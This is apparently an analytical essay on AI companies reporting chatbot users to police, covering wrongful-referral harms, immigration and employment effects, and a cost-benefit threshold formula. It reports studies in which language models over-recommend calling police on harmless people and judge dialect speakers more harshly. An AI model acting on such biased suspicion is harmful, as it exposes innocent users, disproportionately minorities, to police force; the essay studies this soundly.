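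When somebody applies for a job, the Fair Credit Reporting Act generally allows a background-check company to report an arrest for seven years, even if prosecutors dropped the case. The limit does not apply to jobs paying $75,000 or more. Employers in fields such as childcare and security often use FBI records. The National Employment Law Project (2013) reported in *Wanted: Accurate FBI Background Checks for Employment* that about half of these records did not include the final outcome of the case. An employer may therefore see that an applicant was arrested for threatening a mass shooting, but not that a prosecutor dropped the case a week later.

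The US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission advises employers that an arrest does not establish criminal conduct, but it allows them to act on the underlying conduct if that makes the person unfit for the job. A wrongly reported user did write the reported words, so an employer can say it is acting on those words rather than on the arrest.

In *The Edge of Stigma* (2014), Christopher Uggen and colleagues measured how a minor arrest affects a job applicant's chance of a callback. They sent matched pairs of young men to apply for 300 entry-level jobs around Minneapolis. One man in each pair reported a single arrest for disorderly conduct that had not led to a conviction. Employers called back the men who reported the arrest about four percentage points less often than their partners.

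This effect is much smaller than that of a felony conviction. In Devah Pager's *The Mark of a Criminal Record* (2003), a similar experiment in Milwaukee, a drug conviction cut callbacks for white applicants from 34% to 17%. When Uggen's team interviewed the employers, many said they presumed an arrested person innocent and considered how serious the offence was and how long ago it happened.

A wrongly reported user would benefit from the presumption of innocence, but the seriousness of the alleged offence would count against them. Disorderly conduct can mean a noisy argument outside a bar, while a threat to shoot people suggests a risk to everyone in the building. The effect of an arrest after a referral is probably well above four points, though nobody has measured it.

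Many employers will not need a background check to learn of an arrest. IBTimes UK and Wilkins both published the Florida woman's full name about a week after her arrest and a month before her arraignment, so anyone who searches for her will find the accusation first. Some accounts also cover only the most dramatic stage of a case. The OECD's *ChatGPT Detects and Reports Murder Plan, Leading to Arrest in Florida* (2026), an AI-generated entry in a database of AI incidents, summarises the stalking case as a detailed murder plan that led to an arrest, although the man pleaded guilty to lesser offences. A summary like that would be far more misleading about someone whom a court later cleared.

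Detention before trial makes these harms worse. In *The Effects of Pretrial Detention on Conviction, Future Crime, and Employment*, Dobbie, Goldin and Yang (2018) studied defendants in Philadelphia and Miami. Like the study of psychiatric holds, they relied on chance, in this case which bail judge a defendant happened to see. Among defendants whose release depended on the judge, being released before trial raised the chance of having a formal job three to four years later by about nine percentage points. It also lowered the chance of a guilty verdict or plea by about 14 points, mostly because fewer people pleaded guilty.

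That second finding matters here because a detained user with a good defence under *Counterman* might have to wait months in jail to use it, while a plea to a lesser charge could let them go home at once. They would then have a conviction, which would make the company's report look justified in the public record.

### Immigration status

For someone who is not a US citizen, being fingerprinted may be the most important part of an arrest. When the police book an arrested person into jail, they send the person's fingerprints to the FBI, which automatically shares them with the Department of Homeland Security. The local police cannot opt out. If the prints match an immigration record, Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) can ask the jail to hold the person for up to 48 hours past their release time so that its officers can take custody of them. ICE can do this before any conviction, even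 if the police drop the case the same day. The police do not take fingerprints if they only visit the person and give a warning, so whether they make an arrest matters far more to a noncitizen than to a citizen.

The Laken Riley Act, which President Trump signed in January 2025, requires the government to detain certain noncitizens without bond, even if they have not been convicted, after an arrest or charge for burglary, theft, larceny, shoplifting, assaulting a law enforcement officer, or any crime that causes death or serious injury. The Act covers people who entered the country unlawfully, obtained entry by fraud or lacked valid documents. It generally does not cover someone with a valid visa or a green card.

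A written threat is not on the list, so a referral alone should not trigger the Act, but the police visit that follows might. A frightened man who pushes an officer in his doorway can be arrested for assaulting a police officer. If he had entered the country unlawfully, the Act would then require his detention, even if the officers had come because of a short story. Many people who entered unlawfully may now face detention without bond even when the Act does not apply. In September 2025 the Board of Immigration Appeals, which is part of the Justice Department, decided that immigration judges could not release people who had entered without inspection, though many federal judges have since rejected that reading of the law.

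Deportation on criminal grounds usually requires a conviction, but immigration law defines "conviction" broadly. The Florida man in Colton's report pleaded guilty to stalking but avoided a formal conviction because the judge withheld adjudication. For a noncitizen, the same result would count as a conviction, because federal law requires only a guilty plea and some form of punishment. A defence lawyer who doesn't know this could recommend a plea that keeps a client out of prison but gets them deported.

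In 2025, a match in a police database could be enough to put a foreign student's immigration standing at risk. ICE checked the names of about 1.3 million foreign students against the National Crime Information Center, the FBI's main police database. An official later testified that 10 to 20 employees did the work and found about 6,400 matches. The government then terminated thousands of students' records in the system that tracks whether they are in the country lawfully, more than 4,700 according to the American Immigration Lawyers Association.

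The matches included people who had never been convicted. The association collected reports from 327 affected students and recent graduates. Most had had some contact with the police, but in about a third of those cases the authorities had dismissed the matter or never brought charges. Prosecutors had dropped a reckless driving charge against one student in Texas. At a hearing on his case, the judge established that officials had taken about 15 minutes to decide to terminate his record.

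The government's own regulations did not support this, because under them a student loses status over a crime only after a conviction for a violent offence with a possible sentence of more than a year. Students filed more than 100 lawsuits, and judges in more than 50 of them quickly ordered the government to restore records, according to a count by Politico. On 25 April 2025 the government announced that it would restore the records while it wrote a new policy. In May a federal judge in California blocked the government nationwide from arresting the students or ending their status on the same basis while the litigation continued.

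The courts protected most of these students, but only after weeks in which some stopped attending classes, lost jobs that depended on their status or left the country. ICE also issued new guidance allowing it to terminate a student's record when the State Department revoked their visa, which the department can do over an arrest alone.

No publicly known case links a chatbot referral to an immigration arrest or a lost visa, but the steps that could connect them all exist. A company can report a student, the police can arrest the student, and the fingerprints can go to Homeland Security without anyone being required to ask whether the message was a joke.

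### The father whom Google reported

The best-documented case of a technology company wrongly reporting a harmless person involves photographs rather than threats. Kashmir Hill reported it in The New York Times in August 2022, in *A Dad Took Photos of His Naked Toddler for the Doctor*, and identified the father only as Mark.

In February 2021, Mark noticed that his young son's penis was swollen and painful. It was a Friday night during the pandemic, and his wife arranged a video appointment for the next morning. A nurse asked them to send pictures beforehand. Mark took some with his Android phone, the doctor prescribed antibiotics, and the infection cleared up.

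The phone had automatically copied the pictures to Google's servers, where software flagged them. Two days later, Google disabled his account over "harmful content". He lost years of emails, his contacts and his son's baby photographs. Google was also his mobile provider, so he lost his phone number. Without it, he could not receive the security codes he needed for other accounts. He appealed and explained the infection, but Google rejected the appeal.

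Google had also reported him to NCMEC, and the San Francisco police opened an investigation. They obtained warrants for everything Google held about him, including his internet searches, location history and messages. Mark knew nothing about this until December 2021, when the police wrote to tell him that they had investigated him and that the investigation was over. The detective had concluded that no crime had occurred. He had tried to contact Mark, but the phone number and email address no longer worked.

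Mark asked the detective to tell Google that he was innocent, but the detective said he could do nothing. Mark then sent Google the police report himself. The company did not restore the account, and it stood by its decision when Hill asked about the case. Mark decided not to sue because a lawyer estimated that it would cost about $7,000.

Mark suffered lasting harm even though people at Google looked at the pictures, the detective investigated quietly, nobody arrested him, and the police cleared him in writing. No procedure required Google to act on the result. The account suspension did the most lasting damage, though it seems milder than a police visit, and it even prevented the police from hearing his explanation. An AI company that bans a user and refers them to the police could avoid this fairly easily by agreeing to reopen the account when the police report that they found nothing.

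Mark was also better placed than someone reported for a threat, because he had a doctor and a medical record to confirm his account of the pictures. Someone who says that a violent message was a joke will rarely have a witness to confirm it.

### Suing the company or the police

Courts in the United States will seldom compensate a harmless user whom a company reported to the police in good faith, although supporters of earlier reporting assume that a court can do so.

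The Stored Communications Act lets customers sue a provider that unlawfully discloses their messages, but a provider that relied in good faith on the Act's own permissions has a complete defence. In 2017 a federal appeals court used this defence to reject a suit against Verizon, which had given a detective a customer's phone records believing there was an emergency. An AI company that reports a user to the police under the Act's emergency disclosure exception could make the same argument. If courts decide that the Act doesn't cover chatbots, neither the user's right to sue under it nor the company's defence would apply.

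The law protects reports of child sexual abuse material even more explicitly. A provider is liable only if it engaged in intentional misconduct or acted with actual malice or reckless disregard of a substantial risk of harm, which is one reason Mark had a poor chance in court.

Section 836.10 has its own exemption for internet companies, which ensures that Anthropic does not commit a crime by carrying or storing a user's threat. The exemption does not address companies that report someone by mistake.

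A defamation suit is weak because the most damaging part of a referral is the user's own words. The user would have to find a false statement that the company added, such as a claim that they were "planning an attack". Even then, Florida and many other states protect people who report to the police unless they acted out of malice. These rules rightly let a neighbour who hears screams call for help without worrying about a lawsuit. But a company has lawyers, trained staff and a written procedure, so it could reasonably accept more responsibility than a neighbour.

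Suing the police is hard too. A false arrest claim fails if the officers had probable cause, which the chat may have provided. Even without probable cause, qualified immunity often protects officers unless they violated a right that earlier cases had clearly established, and few earlier cases involve chatbots.

### Clearing the record

Many states let people seal the record of an arrest that did not lead to a conviction, so that most employers cannot see it. Florida's law enforcement department automatically seals its own copy when prosecutors drop a case or a jury acquits. The courts and the local police leave theirs unsealed unless the person applies separately, which most people can do only once in their lives.

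The automatic rule also excludes "forcible felonies". Florida's definition of that term includes any felony involving the threat of violence against a person, which may cover written threats. A baseless accusation of this kind could therefore exclude a wrongly reported user from the rule.

When clearing a record requires an application, few people apply. *Expungement of Criminal Convictions* (J. J. Prescott and Sonja Starr, 2020) found that only 6.5% of eligible people in Michigan cleared their records within five years of becoming eligible. The study covered convictions, but paperwork, fees and not knowing about the procedure would also deter someone with only an arrest. Sealing an arrest record does not remove news stories, and an applicant for US citizenship still has to disclose a sealed arrest.

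A user whom the police visited but did not arrest may have no arrest record to seal, but the police can still keep a record of the call. A dispatcher may see it the next time somebody phones about that address. Officers who read "threatened mass shooting" in that record could arrive expecting danger, even if the earlier officers had found that the user was writing a novel.

When a provider voluntarily gives someone's messages to a state or local agency, California's Electronic Communications Privacy Act requires the agency to destroy them within 90 days, unless it has consent, a court order or another specified reason to keep them. The law does not bind the FBI, which has received at least some of OpenAI's referrals.

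All these remedies depend on the user knowing about the referral. Mark found out because the police had used warrants, and California generally requires the police to notify the target of a warrant for electronic data. The police don't need a warrant when a company volunteers a conversation, and no company has promised to tell the user afterwards. A user can ask the FBI for their file, but the law allows the agency to withhold records that would interfere with an investigation or identify a confidential source. Someone who has their visa revoked, or loses a job offer after a background check, might never connect this with something they typed to a chatbot months earlier.

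## Who bears more of the risk

If a citizen and a foreign student are arrested for typing the same joke, both could lose their jobs, but the student could also lose a visa. A harmless user's race, disability, language or country can also make a company more likely to report them, and can make the police treat them worse after a report.

No AI company has published a breakdown of its referrals by any of these characteristics. The evidence on who gets reported comes from tests in which researchers gave language models similar tasks, and the evidence on how police treat them comes from ordinary police work.

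### How unequal reporting and unequal treatment multiply

Suppose a chatbot has two groups of harmless users, A and B. The company reports group B somewhat more often than group A, and the police use force against group B more often when they visit.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless users | 10 million | 10 million |
| Harmless users the company reports | 100 | 150 |
| Share of visits in which police use force | 2% | 4% |
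| Harmless users who experience force | 2 | 6 |

In this invented example, a harmless person in group B is 1.5 times as likely to be reported and, once reported, twice as likely to face police force, so the overall risk of being reported and facing force is three times as high. Real gaps would multiply in the same way. An auditor who examined only the company would find just the 1.5-fold gap in reporting and might think it tolerable.

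If the company reported both groups at the same rate, police would still use twice as much force against group B as against group A. To close the gap without any change in how police behave, the company would have to report group B half as often as group A. It would then probably miss more of the dangerous people in group B.

### Models that recommend calling the police

Jain, Calacci and Wilson (2024), in *As an AI Language Model, "Yes I Would Recommend Calling the Police"*, tested models on a decision similar to reporting a user to the police. They used 928 short home-camera videos posted on Amazon's Ring Neighbors app in 2019, from the areas around Los Angeles, San Francisco and New York. Each showed one person near a home. Paid annotators recorded what the person was doing, and about 39% of the videos showed a theft or a break-in. The researchers gave frames from each video to GPT-4,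 Gemini 1.0 and Claude 3 Sonnet, and asked in separate prompts whether a crime was happening and whether somebody should call the police.

Claude recommended calling the police for 43% of the videos that showed no crime, and Gemini did so for 38.5%. GPT-4 did so for 12%, not counting the many times it refused to answer.

GPT-4 and Gemini recommended calling the police less often in whiter areas, even though the prompts did not mention the neighbourhood. This held after the researchers controlled for the activity, the time of day, the person's skin tone and gender, and local incomes and house prices. The estimated difference between an area with no white residents and an all-white one was 31 percentage points for GPT-4 and 16 for Gemini. Claude's difference was smaller and could be due to chance. Darker skin did not make any of the models significantly more likely to recommend calling the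 police. The models may have responded to something else in the pictures, such as the kind of street, but the study can't establish what.

This is weaker evidence of harm to innocent people than it first appears. In a simple comparison of harmless videos, no model's false alarm rate differed significantly between majority-white and other areas. The racial pattern appears only after statistical adjustment, and for GPT-4 it is based on 257 videos. The models are also long out of date, and doorbell videos are very different from private conversations.

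### Dialect, and what newer models do

A user's spelling and grammar can suggest their race even if they never mention it. *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (Hofmann et al., 2024) tested how language models judged speakers based on texts in African American English and standard American English. In one test, the models decided a hypothetical trial in which the only evidence was something the defendant had said. They convicted speakers of African American English about 69% of the time and speakers of standard English about 62% of the time. In a hypothetical murder case, they also chose the death penalty more often for speakers of African American English.

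Models trained with human feedback showed less open prejudice but stronger hidden prejudice. A company could therefore ask its model direct questions about Black people, get unobjectionable answers, and miss the hidden prejudice.

Those models are now mostly of historical interest, but somewhat later ones behave similarly. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues, 2026) tested Llama 3.1, DeepSeek-V3 and a small GPT-4 model on 2,019 pairs of tweets with the same meaning in the two dialects. The models rated each tweet for traits such as intelligence, politeness and aggression, and rated the African American English versions less favourably. The gaps were mostly small or moderate when a model rated one tweet at a time, and larger when it was given both together. For DeepSeek-V3, they grew by about half on average.

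That second result matters if a company uses a model to sort flagged conversations by urgency. Sorting means comparing one user's words with another's, so it could bring out a prejudice that tests on single messages would underestimate.

The problem extends beyond American dialects. In *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions*, Abdullah and Orji (2026) added Nigerian Standard English and Nigerian Pidgin to a test of housing-related judgements and found hidden bias linked to both race and the prestige of a variety of English. People who learned English as a second language might face similar bias, though this test doesn't measure it.

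The most relevant test of recent models is in *Auditing demographic bias in AI-based emergency police dispatch* (2026). Guey, Zhang and colleagues asked 11 models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.2, to assign mock emergency calls to one of five levels of urgency. They wrote 15 pairs of calls in English and Mandarin. The calls in each pair differed in only one detail, such as whether the caller described a suspect as a Black man or mentioned Islamic dress.

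In calls about violence in progress, the detail made almost no difference. In ambiguous calls, it shifted the urgency rating by about a fifth of a level on average, and all 34 shifts of half a level or more were in these calls. Signs that someone was Muslim had the largest effect, but not always in the same direction. In English, they raised the urgency of a call about a man who left a backpack at a subway station by about 0.4 of a level. They lowered the urgency of a call about a man loitering near a monument, mainly because Claude and DeepSeek rated it much lower.

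Describing the suspect as Black had small, mixed effects. It slightly raised the urgency of a call about an aggressive drunk outside a bar and lowered the urgency of one about a man following the caller home. Guey and colleagues suggest that safety training may have focused on explicit mentions of race. If so, the hidden dialect bias could remain even in models that handle the words "Black man" carefully.

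None of this evidence shows how an AI company's own detectors behave, because outsiders can't test them. But conversations near the threshold for referral to the police are ambiguous almost by definition, and a user's name or religion is most likely to change the decision in those cases.

### Jokes, lyrics, scripture and politics

Some people face more risk because of what they write about. *Cross-Platform Violence Detection on Social Media* (2025) describes a dataset of posts for studying violence detection and gives the rules for labelling them. "Hang the traitors" counts as political violence, and a death threat counts even if the writer could not carry it out, because it can cause psychological harm. Jokes are exempt if the context makes clear that they are jokes.

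These rules make sense for public posts, but a private message to a chatbot can't frighten a politician who never sees it. A detector built on such labels would therefore flag many people who pose no danger. People who are angry about politics are especially likely to name a real target. In 1966, an 18-year-old at an antiwar rally said that if the army made him carry a rifle, the first man he wanted in his sights was President Lyndon Johnson. A reviewer who saw only that sentence would find a weapon and a named target, but the Supreme Court treated it as political exaggeration and overturned his conviction in *Watts v. United States* (1969).

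Religious texts contain violence too. Psalm 137 ends by blessing whoever dashes Babylon's infants against the rocks, and a user might well ask a chatbot how to interpret it. The results on Islamic dress suggest that a Muslim who asks about a violent passage could be treated differently, though nobody seems to have tested this.

Human reviewers bring their own assumptions to fiction. In *The Threatening Nature of "Rap" Music* (2016), Adam Dunbar, Charis Kubrin and Nicholas Scurich gave people the same violent lyrics but told some they were from a rap song and others they were from a country song. People who thought they were reading rap judged the lyrics more offensive and took them more literally. A young man who uses a chatbot to write rap may therefore find it harder than someone working on a crime novel to convince a reviewer that he is writing fiction.

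Translation is another source of error. In October 2017, Israeli police arrested a Palestinian construction worker over a photo he had posted on Facebook with the caption "good morning" in Arabic. Facebook's software had translated the caption into Hebrew as "attack them". Haaretz reported that no Arabic-speaking officer read the post before the arrest. The police released him after a few hours.

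Translation software has improved greatly since then, but safety filters may still be less reliable in languages with little training data. *UbuntuGuard* (2026), a benchmark for African languages, aims to expose such differences. A company can reduce the risk by requiring a reviewer who reads the user's language well, including its slang.

### Race and police force in the United States

Black men in the US are about two and a half times as likely as white men to be killed by police. Equitable Growth's *Race and the use of force by police* explains that this figure alone doesn't show how officers treat people, because the gap could come from more frequent encounters with the police, more dangerous encounters, or both.

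Researchers disagree about whether to measure police use of force per resident or per encounter. A rate per resident combines the chance of encountering the police with the chance that they use force during the encounter. For a reported user, the police are already on their way, so the chance of force during the encounter matters more.

*Contacts Between Police and the Public, 2022* (Tapp and Davis, 2024), a report on a government survey, found that 3.7% of Black residents who had contact with the police that year experienced nonfatal force or the threat of it, compared with 1.4% of white residents who had contact, a ratio of about 2.6. The ratio among all residents was only about 2 because white residents were more likely to have had contact with the police (20% against 16%). Accounting for contacts therefore widens the racial gap in this survey, although people often cite the number of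 contacts to argue that such gaps are exaggerated.

Different kinds of police contact, such as traffic stops and calls for help, are also not comparable. The economist Roland Fryer found no racial difference in shootings during police encounters in Houston, though he found more non-lethal force against Black people elsewhere. Dean Knox, Will Lowe and Jonathan Mummolo replied in 2020 that comparing only people whom the police stopped can hide bias. If officers stop Black people on weaker grounds, the records include more Black people who were doing nothing dangerous, which makes force against Black people look rarer than it should.

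The best evidence that applies to a referral comes from emergency calls, where officers do not choose whom to approach. *Does Race Matter for Police Use of Force?* (Hoekstra and Sloan, 2022) covers 1.6 million such calls in two cities where dispatchers had no discretion over which officer to send, so white and minority officers went to comparable calls. White officers increased their use of force much more than minority officers did when sent to neighbourhoods with more minority residents.

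The researchers estimate that this made Black civilians 55% more likely to experience force, and Hispanic civilians 75% more likely, than if white officers had increased force only as much as their minority colleagues. They also estimate a fivefold difference for shootings, but this figure is probably much less certain because shootings are rare. The comparison treats minority officers as the standard, so it would miss any bias that all officers share. The study covers only two cities, but a referral resembles an emergency call more than a traffic stop, because in both a referral and a call someone else tells the police where to go.

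### Indigenous people in Canada

Tracking (In)Justice's *Police-involved Deaths are on the Rise, as are Racial Disparities in Canada* reports, from data up to June 2022, that Indigenous people died in police use of force at almost eight times the rate of white people, and Black people at almost six times the rate. Like most of the Canadian figures, these compare deaths with population, so they would overstate the difference in danger per police visit if Indigenous and Black people also meet the police more often than white people do.

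British Columbia's police watchdog investigates cases in which someone dies or suffers serious injury. Indigenous people are about 6% of the province's population, 18% of those involved in the watchdog's investigations, and almost 29% of those in its firearm cases, according to Energeticcity.ca's *Indigenous people are overrepresented in police watchdog cases* (2025). More frequent contact with police can't easily explain the rise from 18% to 29% on its own, because both figures cover only people who had already had a serious encounter. The people in firearm cases may still have differed in other ways, such as whether they had a weapon.

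In June 2020, police in Edmundston, New Brunswick, went to check on Chantel Moore, a 26-year-old woman from the Tla-o-qui-aht First Nation. A former boyfriend had asked for the visit because messages from her account worried him. An officer shot and killed her, and said afterwards that she had come towards him with a knife. Prosecutors did not charge the officer.

Investigations of police officers usually end without charges. Tracking (In)Justice's *Tracking Police Oversight* counted 266 investigated cases from 2020 to 2025 with known outcomes, about 96% of which led to no charges. That figure doesn't show how many officers deserved a charge, but it gives a harmless user's family little reason to expect the courts to remedy harm done by police at the user's home.

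### People whose behaviour officers misread

Officers who expect an attacker want the person they meet to respond, make eye contact, keep still and follow orders. An autistic person may do none of these things, and may reach for a familiar object or run from the noise. A deaf person may not know that the officers are shouting orders.

In September 2017, Oklahoma City police shot and killed Magdiel Sanchez, a deaf man who was holding a metal pipe outside his home, while neighbours shouted that he couldn't hear. In April 2025, a caller in Pocatello, Idaho, reported a man with a knife who seemed to be drunk. He was Victor Perez, a 17-year-old with autism and cerebral palsy who did not speak. He did have a knife, but the caller had mistaken his disability for drunkenness. Officers fired from the other side of a fence within seconds of arriving, and he later died.

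Julianna Rava and colleagues (2017) found that about one in five autistic young people in a national US study had been stopped and questioned by police by age 21, and about one in twenty had been arrested. Erin McCauley (2017) estimated that 43% of Americans with disabilities had been arrested by age 28, compared with 30% of those without. Among Black people with disabilities, the figure was 55%. These numbers include justified arrests, so they don't directly measure how often people with disabilities are misread.

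If a user has mentioned being deaf or autistic, the company could tell the police, who might then bring an interpreter or turn off the sirens. This would give the police medical information about someone who may be harmless, but the argument for sharing it is strong if armed officers are going to the door anyway.

### The same referral in different countries

Most police officers in England and Wales do not carry guns, and police there usually shoot dead only a few people a year. US police shoot dead more than a thousand a year, dozens of times as many per resident. American officers also meet far more armed people, but a harmless user whom they mistake for one is still in danger. In Brazil, where OpenAI's report about the farmer ended up, police have killed more than 6,000 people a year recently, and more than four in five of them were Black.

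None of the six companies that Cheon and colleagues studied has published separate criteria for different countries, and the researchers want companies to disclose whether they use any. A single worldwide standard may be unfair because the same mistake could lead to a conversation with police in Leeds but a killing in Rio de Janeiro.

Users face a different danger where criticizing the government is a crime. In 2023, a Saudi court sentenced Mohammed al-Ghamdi, a retired teacher, to death over his posts on X and activity on YouTube. An appeals court overturned the sentence, and he later received 30 years in prison.

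A company that reports only threats of violence to the police would not report ordinary dissent, but an angry user may combine the two. For example, a user might complain about corruption for weeks and then write that somebody should shoot the minister. If the company sends the police the account details and the surrounding conversation, it identifies a critic to the state. It may also disclose the user's religion or sexuality, which can be dangerous in some countries.

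Giving a user's information to the authorities can lead to a long prison sentence. Yahoo gave the Chinese authorities information that helped them identify Shi Tao, a journalist who had emailed a government order about the anniversary of the Tiananmen Square killings to a website abroad. In 2005 a court sentenced him to ten years in prison. Yahoo was responding to a government demand, not making a referral.

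US law may provide some protection. If the Stored Communications Act covers chatbots, its emergency exception would let a company send a conversation only to a "governmental entity", which the Act defines as a federal, state or local body in the United States. The company could therefore report a user to the FBI but not directly to a foreign police force. The FBI could then decline to pass the conversation on, but no company has promised to ask it to do so. Treaties on legal assistance commonly let the US refuse foreign requests that concern political offences, but the FBI can volunteer a tip without going through that process.

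### Who is harmed when nobody reports

The points above support making fewer referrals, but ignoring a real threat also harms some groups more than others. A man who tells a chatbot that he will kill his wife, for example, is threatening one of the most common kinds of murder of women. Intimate partners killed about a third of the women murdered in the US in 2021, compared with about 6% of the men, according to the Bureau of Justice Statistics.

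Black and Indigenous women are killed at higher rates than other American women, so the communities most exposed to police force are also at serious risk when threats go unreported. Some women in these communities might still rather be warned than have the police visit. An abused woman can also be wrongly reported herself if she writes, in fear or anger, that she wants her husband dead.

Hate attacks raise the same problem. In 2021, a student in New York State wrote in a school assignment that he planned a murder-suicide. The police took him for a psychiatric evaluation, where he said he had been joking, and the hospital released him. The following May, he killed ten Black people at a supermarket in Buffalo after months of planning in a private online diary. A company that had read such a diary and stayed silent would have failed the Black residents he was targeting. The case gives less support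 to lowering the threshold for reporting, since someone did report him in 2021 and the hospital released him anyway.

A model can also fail victims in minority areas by recommending a call to the police less often. When a Ring video showed a theft or break-in, Gemini recommended calling the police 65% of the time in majority-white areas and 52% in other areas. Claude's figures were much closer, at 48% and 45%. GPT-4 recommended calling less often in majority-white areas, but that difference could be due to chance. When a model treats a call about being followed home as less urgent because the follower is Black, the caller gets a slower response. An audit that measures only excessive suspicion would count that lower urgency as an improvement.

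### Should the threshold depend on who or where the user is?

A company might set a higher threshold for reporting users who face more danger from the police. That would spare some harmless people, but it would also leave more partners and neighbours of users in these groups unprotected. The company would have to infer users' race or disability from their conversations, which would invade their privacy. Setting different thresholds by race would probably also be unlawful in the US.

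Treating everyone identically doesn't produce equal results either, because groups differ in how often their members are violent. Men commit about nine in ten homicides worldwide. In the earlier hypothetical example, one user in a million was planning an attack and 45% of referrals were correct. If half of those users were men and men made up 90% of the attackers, 59% of referrals of men would be correct, but only 14% of referrals of women. To make referrals equally reliable for both sexes, the company would have to report men for words that it would overlook from women.

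Hiding the user's characteristics from the model can remove useful information as well as prejudice. Nguyen and Lin (2026), in *Is Your Neighborhood Safe?*, asked seven models how safe it was to walk alone at night in 186 neighbourhoods of Chicago and Los Angeles. When the models had the neighbourhood's name, their ratings roughly followed recorded violent crime, but they also rated areas with more Black residents in Chicago, and more Hispanic residents in Los Angeles, as less safe. In Los Angeles this remained true after accounting for crime and income, while in Chicago race and recorded crime were too closely related to separate.

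When Nguyen and Lin replaced neighbourhood names with map coordinates, most of the models gave nearly every neighbourhood the same rating, which removed both the bias and the accuracy. GPT-4o still distinguished between places, which suggests that a more capable model may recognise a location from its coordinates.

For referrals, the accuracy lost by ignoring a person's neighbourhood should matter less. The conversation may be strong evidence of whether that person means a threat, and the neighbourhood's crime rate adds very little. A company could therefore leave the neighbourhood out of the decision to report, and use the address only to work out which police force to contact.

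The user's country is harder to ignore, because it determines what the police may do with the report. A higher bar for reporting in countries with brutal police would at least be based on how the police behave and not on who the user is. But if a man in such a country tells a chatbot that he will kill his wife tonight, she may have nobody but the police to call.

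## How high the bar should be

A company that reads such a threat has to weigh the danger to the wife's life against the harm of reporting a man who would never hurt her. It will rarely be certain whether he would, so it has to decide how likely the danger must be before it calls the police.

### A formula for the threshold

Let p be the chance that the danger is real. B is the harm a referral averts if the danger is real, and H is the harm it does to the user if it is not. K is the cost of deterring other people from seeking help, which arises whether or not this user is dangerous. A referral does more good than harm if

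pB > (1 − p)H + K

Collecting the terms with p on one side gives p(B + H) > H + K, so the company should refer if

p > (H + K) / (B + H)

The harms need a common unit, and one life is convenient. Nobody has measured B, H or K, so the values here are invented. Suppose referring a dangerous user has a 30% chance of saving one life, so B is 0.3. The chance is well below 100% because the user might have given up the plan anyway and the police might fail to stop it. Suppose also that a hundred mistaken referrals do as much harm as one death, so H is 0.01. If referrals deter nobody from seeking help, the bar is 0.01 divided by 0.31, or about 3%.

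| Assumption | B | H | K | Bar | Harmless users per dangerous user at the bar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The police are the best hope | 0.3 | 0.01 | 0 | 3% | 30 |
| Referrals also deter people from seeking help | 0.3 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 10% | 9 |
| Another response would avert most of the harm | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0 | 17% | 5 |
| Another response would work, and referrals deter people | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 50% | 1 |
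| A mistaken referral is ten times as harmful | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0 | 25% | 3 |

On the assumptions in the top row, people who want earlier reporting could defend referring as many as 30 harmless users for each dangerous one. The jurist William Blackstone wrote in the 1760s that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer, which implies a bar of about 91% for a conviction. The bar for a referral can be much lower because a referral is meant to start an inquiry, not to punish anyone. But this argument is weaker the more directly a referral leads to a cell or a hospital ward.

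When someone may be about to kill, the harm to wrongly reported users does not by itself justify a high bar. If K is zero, the bar reaches 50% only when H is as large as B, which would mean that three or four mistaken referrals are as bad as a death. That may be true of the worst mistaken referrals, but it is hard to believe of the average one. The risk that officers shoot a harmless user adds little to H. If one mistaken referral in a thousand ended in a death, H would rise by only 0.001.

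The bar is even lower for mass killings. The Tumbler Ridge attacker killed eight people, so a 5% chance of preventing such an attack is worth 0.4 of a life, and the bar falls to about 2%. The bar rises quickly for lesser violence. If a user threatens a punch, and a referral would avert harm worth 0.01 of a life, the company should be at least 50% sure before referring them. This is a good reason to refer only threats of death or serious injury.

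A bar of 3% is still stricter than it sounds, because so few users are dangerous. In the earlier invented example, fewer than one in a thousand people the software flagged were planning an attack. To reach 3%, the reviewer would need evidence that multiplied the odds almost fortyfold.

### What moves the bar

B measures how much the police add to the next best response, not how severe the attack would be. If a relative could remove the guns or a counsellor could calm the user down, most of the benefit is available without a referral, and the bar rises from 3% to 17%. The company may also be able to help directly. Rijo reports that OpenAI is giving ChatGPT the ability to end a chat when a user keeps fixating on hurting another person, but that would not protect a wife whose husband already has a knife.

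Doubts about whether the police would act effectively also lower B. Someone who thinks a referral in the Tumbler Ridge case would have led only to another inconclusive visit should put B far below 0.3.

The Florida stalking case supports a higher value, because the police found the woman and a court ordered the man to stay away from her. It also shows that a referral can be useful after a threat's stated deadline. According to Asia Business Daily's *US Man Who Told ChatGPT "I'll Kill My Ex-Girlfriend" Arrested* (2026), he told ChatGPT in March that he would kill her by the end of the month. OpenAI's report reached the FBI in May. If both dates are right, the report arrived weeks after his deadline, but he was still harassing her.

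K is the hardest of the three to estimate. A value of 0.02 means one extra death for every 50 referrals. OpenAI now makes at least 800 referrals a year, so for K to be that high, deterrence would have to cause about 16 deaths a year among people who kept quiet. That is possible, since more than a million users a week discuss suicide or self-harm, but there is no good evidence for it.

Users keep quiet because of what they have heard about the practice, and one more referral hardly changes that. K is therefore close to zero for a reviewer judging a single conversation, though it could be large for the executives who set the policy. The executives should estimate how many more people would keep quiet if the company lowered its bar, and then set a rule for reviewers, who would leave deterrence out if they each did the calculation themselves.

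Deterrence also helps explain why suicidal users are different. If K is as large as B, the bar reaches 100%, and no referral is worth making, however certain the danger. That could be true of self-harm, but when a user threatens to kill someone else, the evidence of deterrence is weaker and the alternatives to referral are worse.

Reviewers may also overestimate p, the probability that a user is dangerous. After reading a vivid description of a murder, a reviewer may feel 30% sure that the user is dangerous when only 3% of such users are. If reviewers overestimate tenfold, a company that wants to refer users only when the real probability is at least 3% must tell them to wait until they feel about 30% sure. The company can measure the overestimate only by learning what happened after past referrals.

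To check its bar for police referrals, a company should ask its reviewers to record how confident they were in each case and look separately at the outcomes of the doubtful ones. The average accuracy of all referrals is not enough, because even if 45% are correct, the weakest might have had only a 1% chance of being right, and those are the ones to drop.

The threat of lawsuits leads companies to set a lower bar than the formula gives. A company that counted only its own legal costs would set H close to zero and report almost anything alarming to the police.

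### Is it worse to harm someone than to let harm happen?

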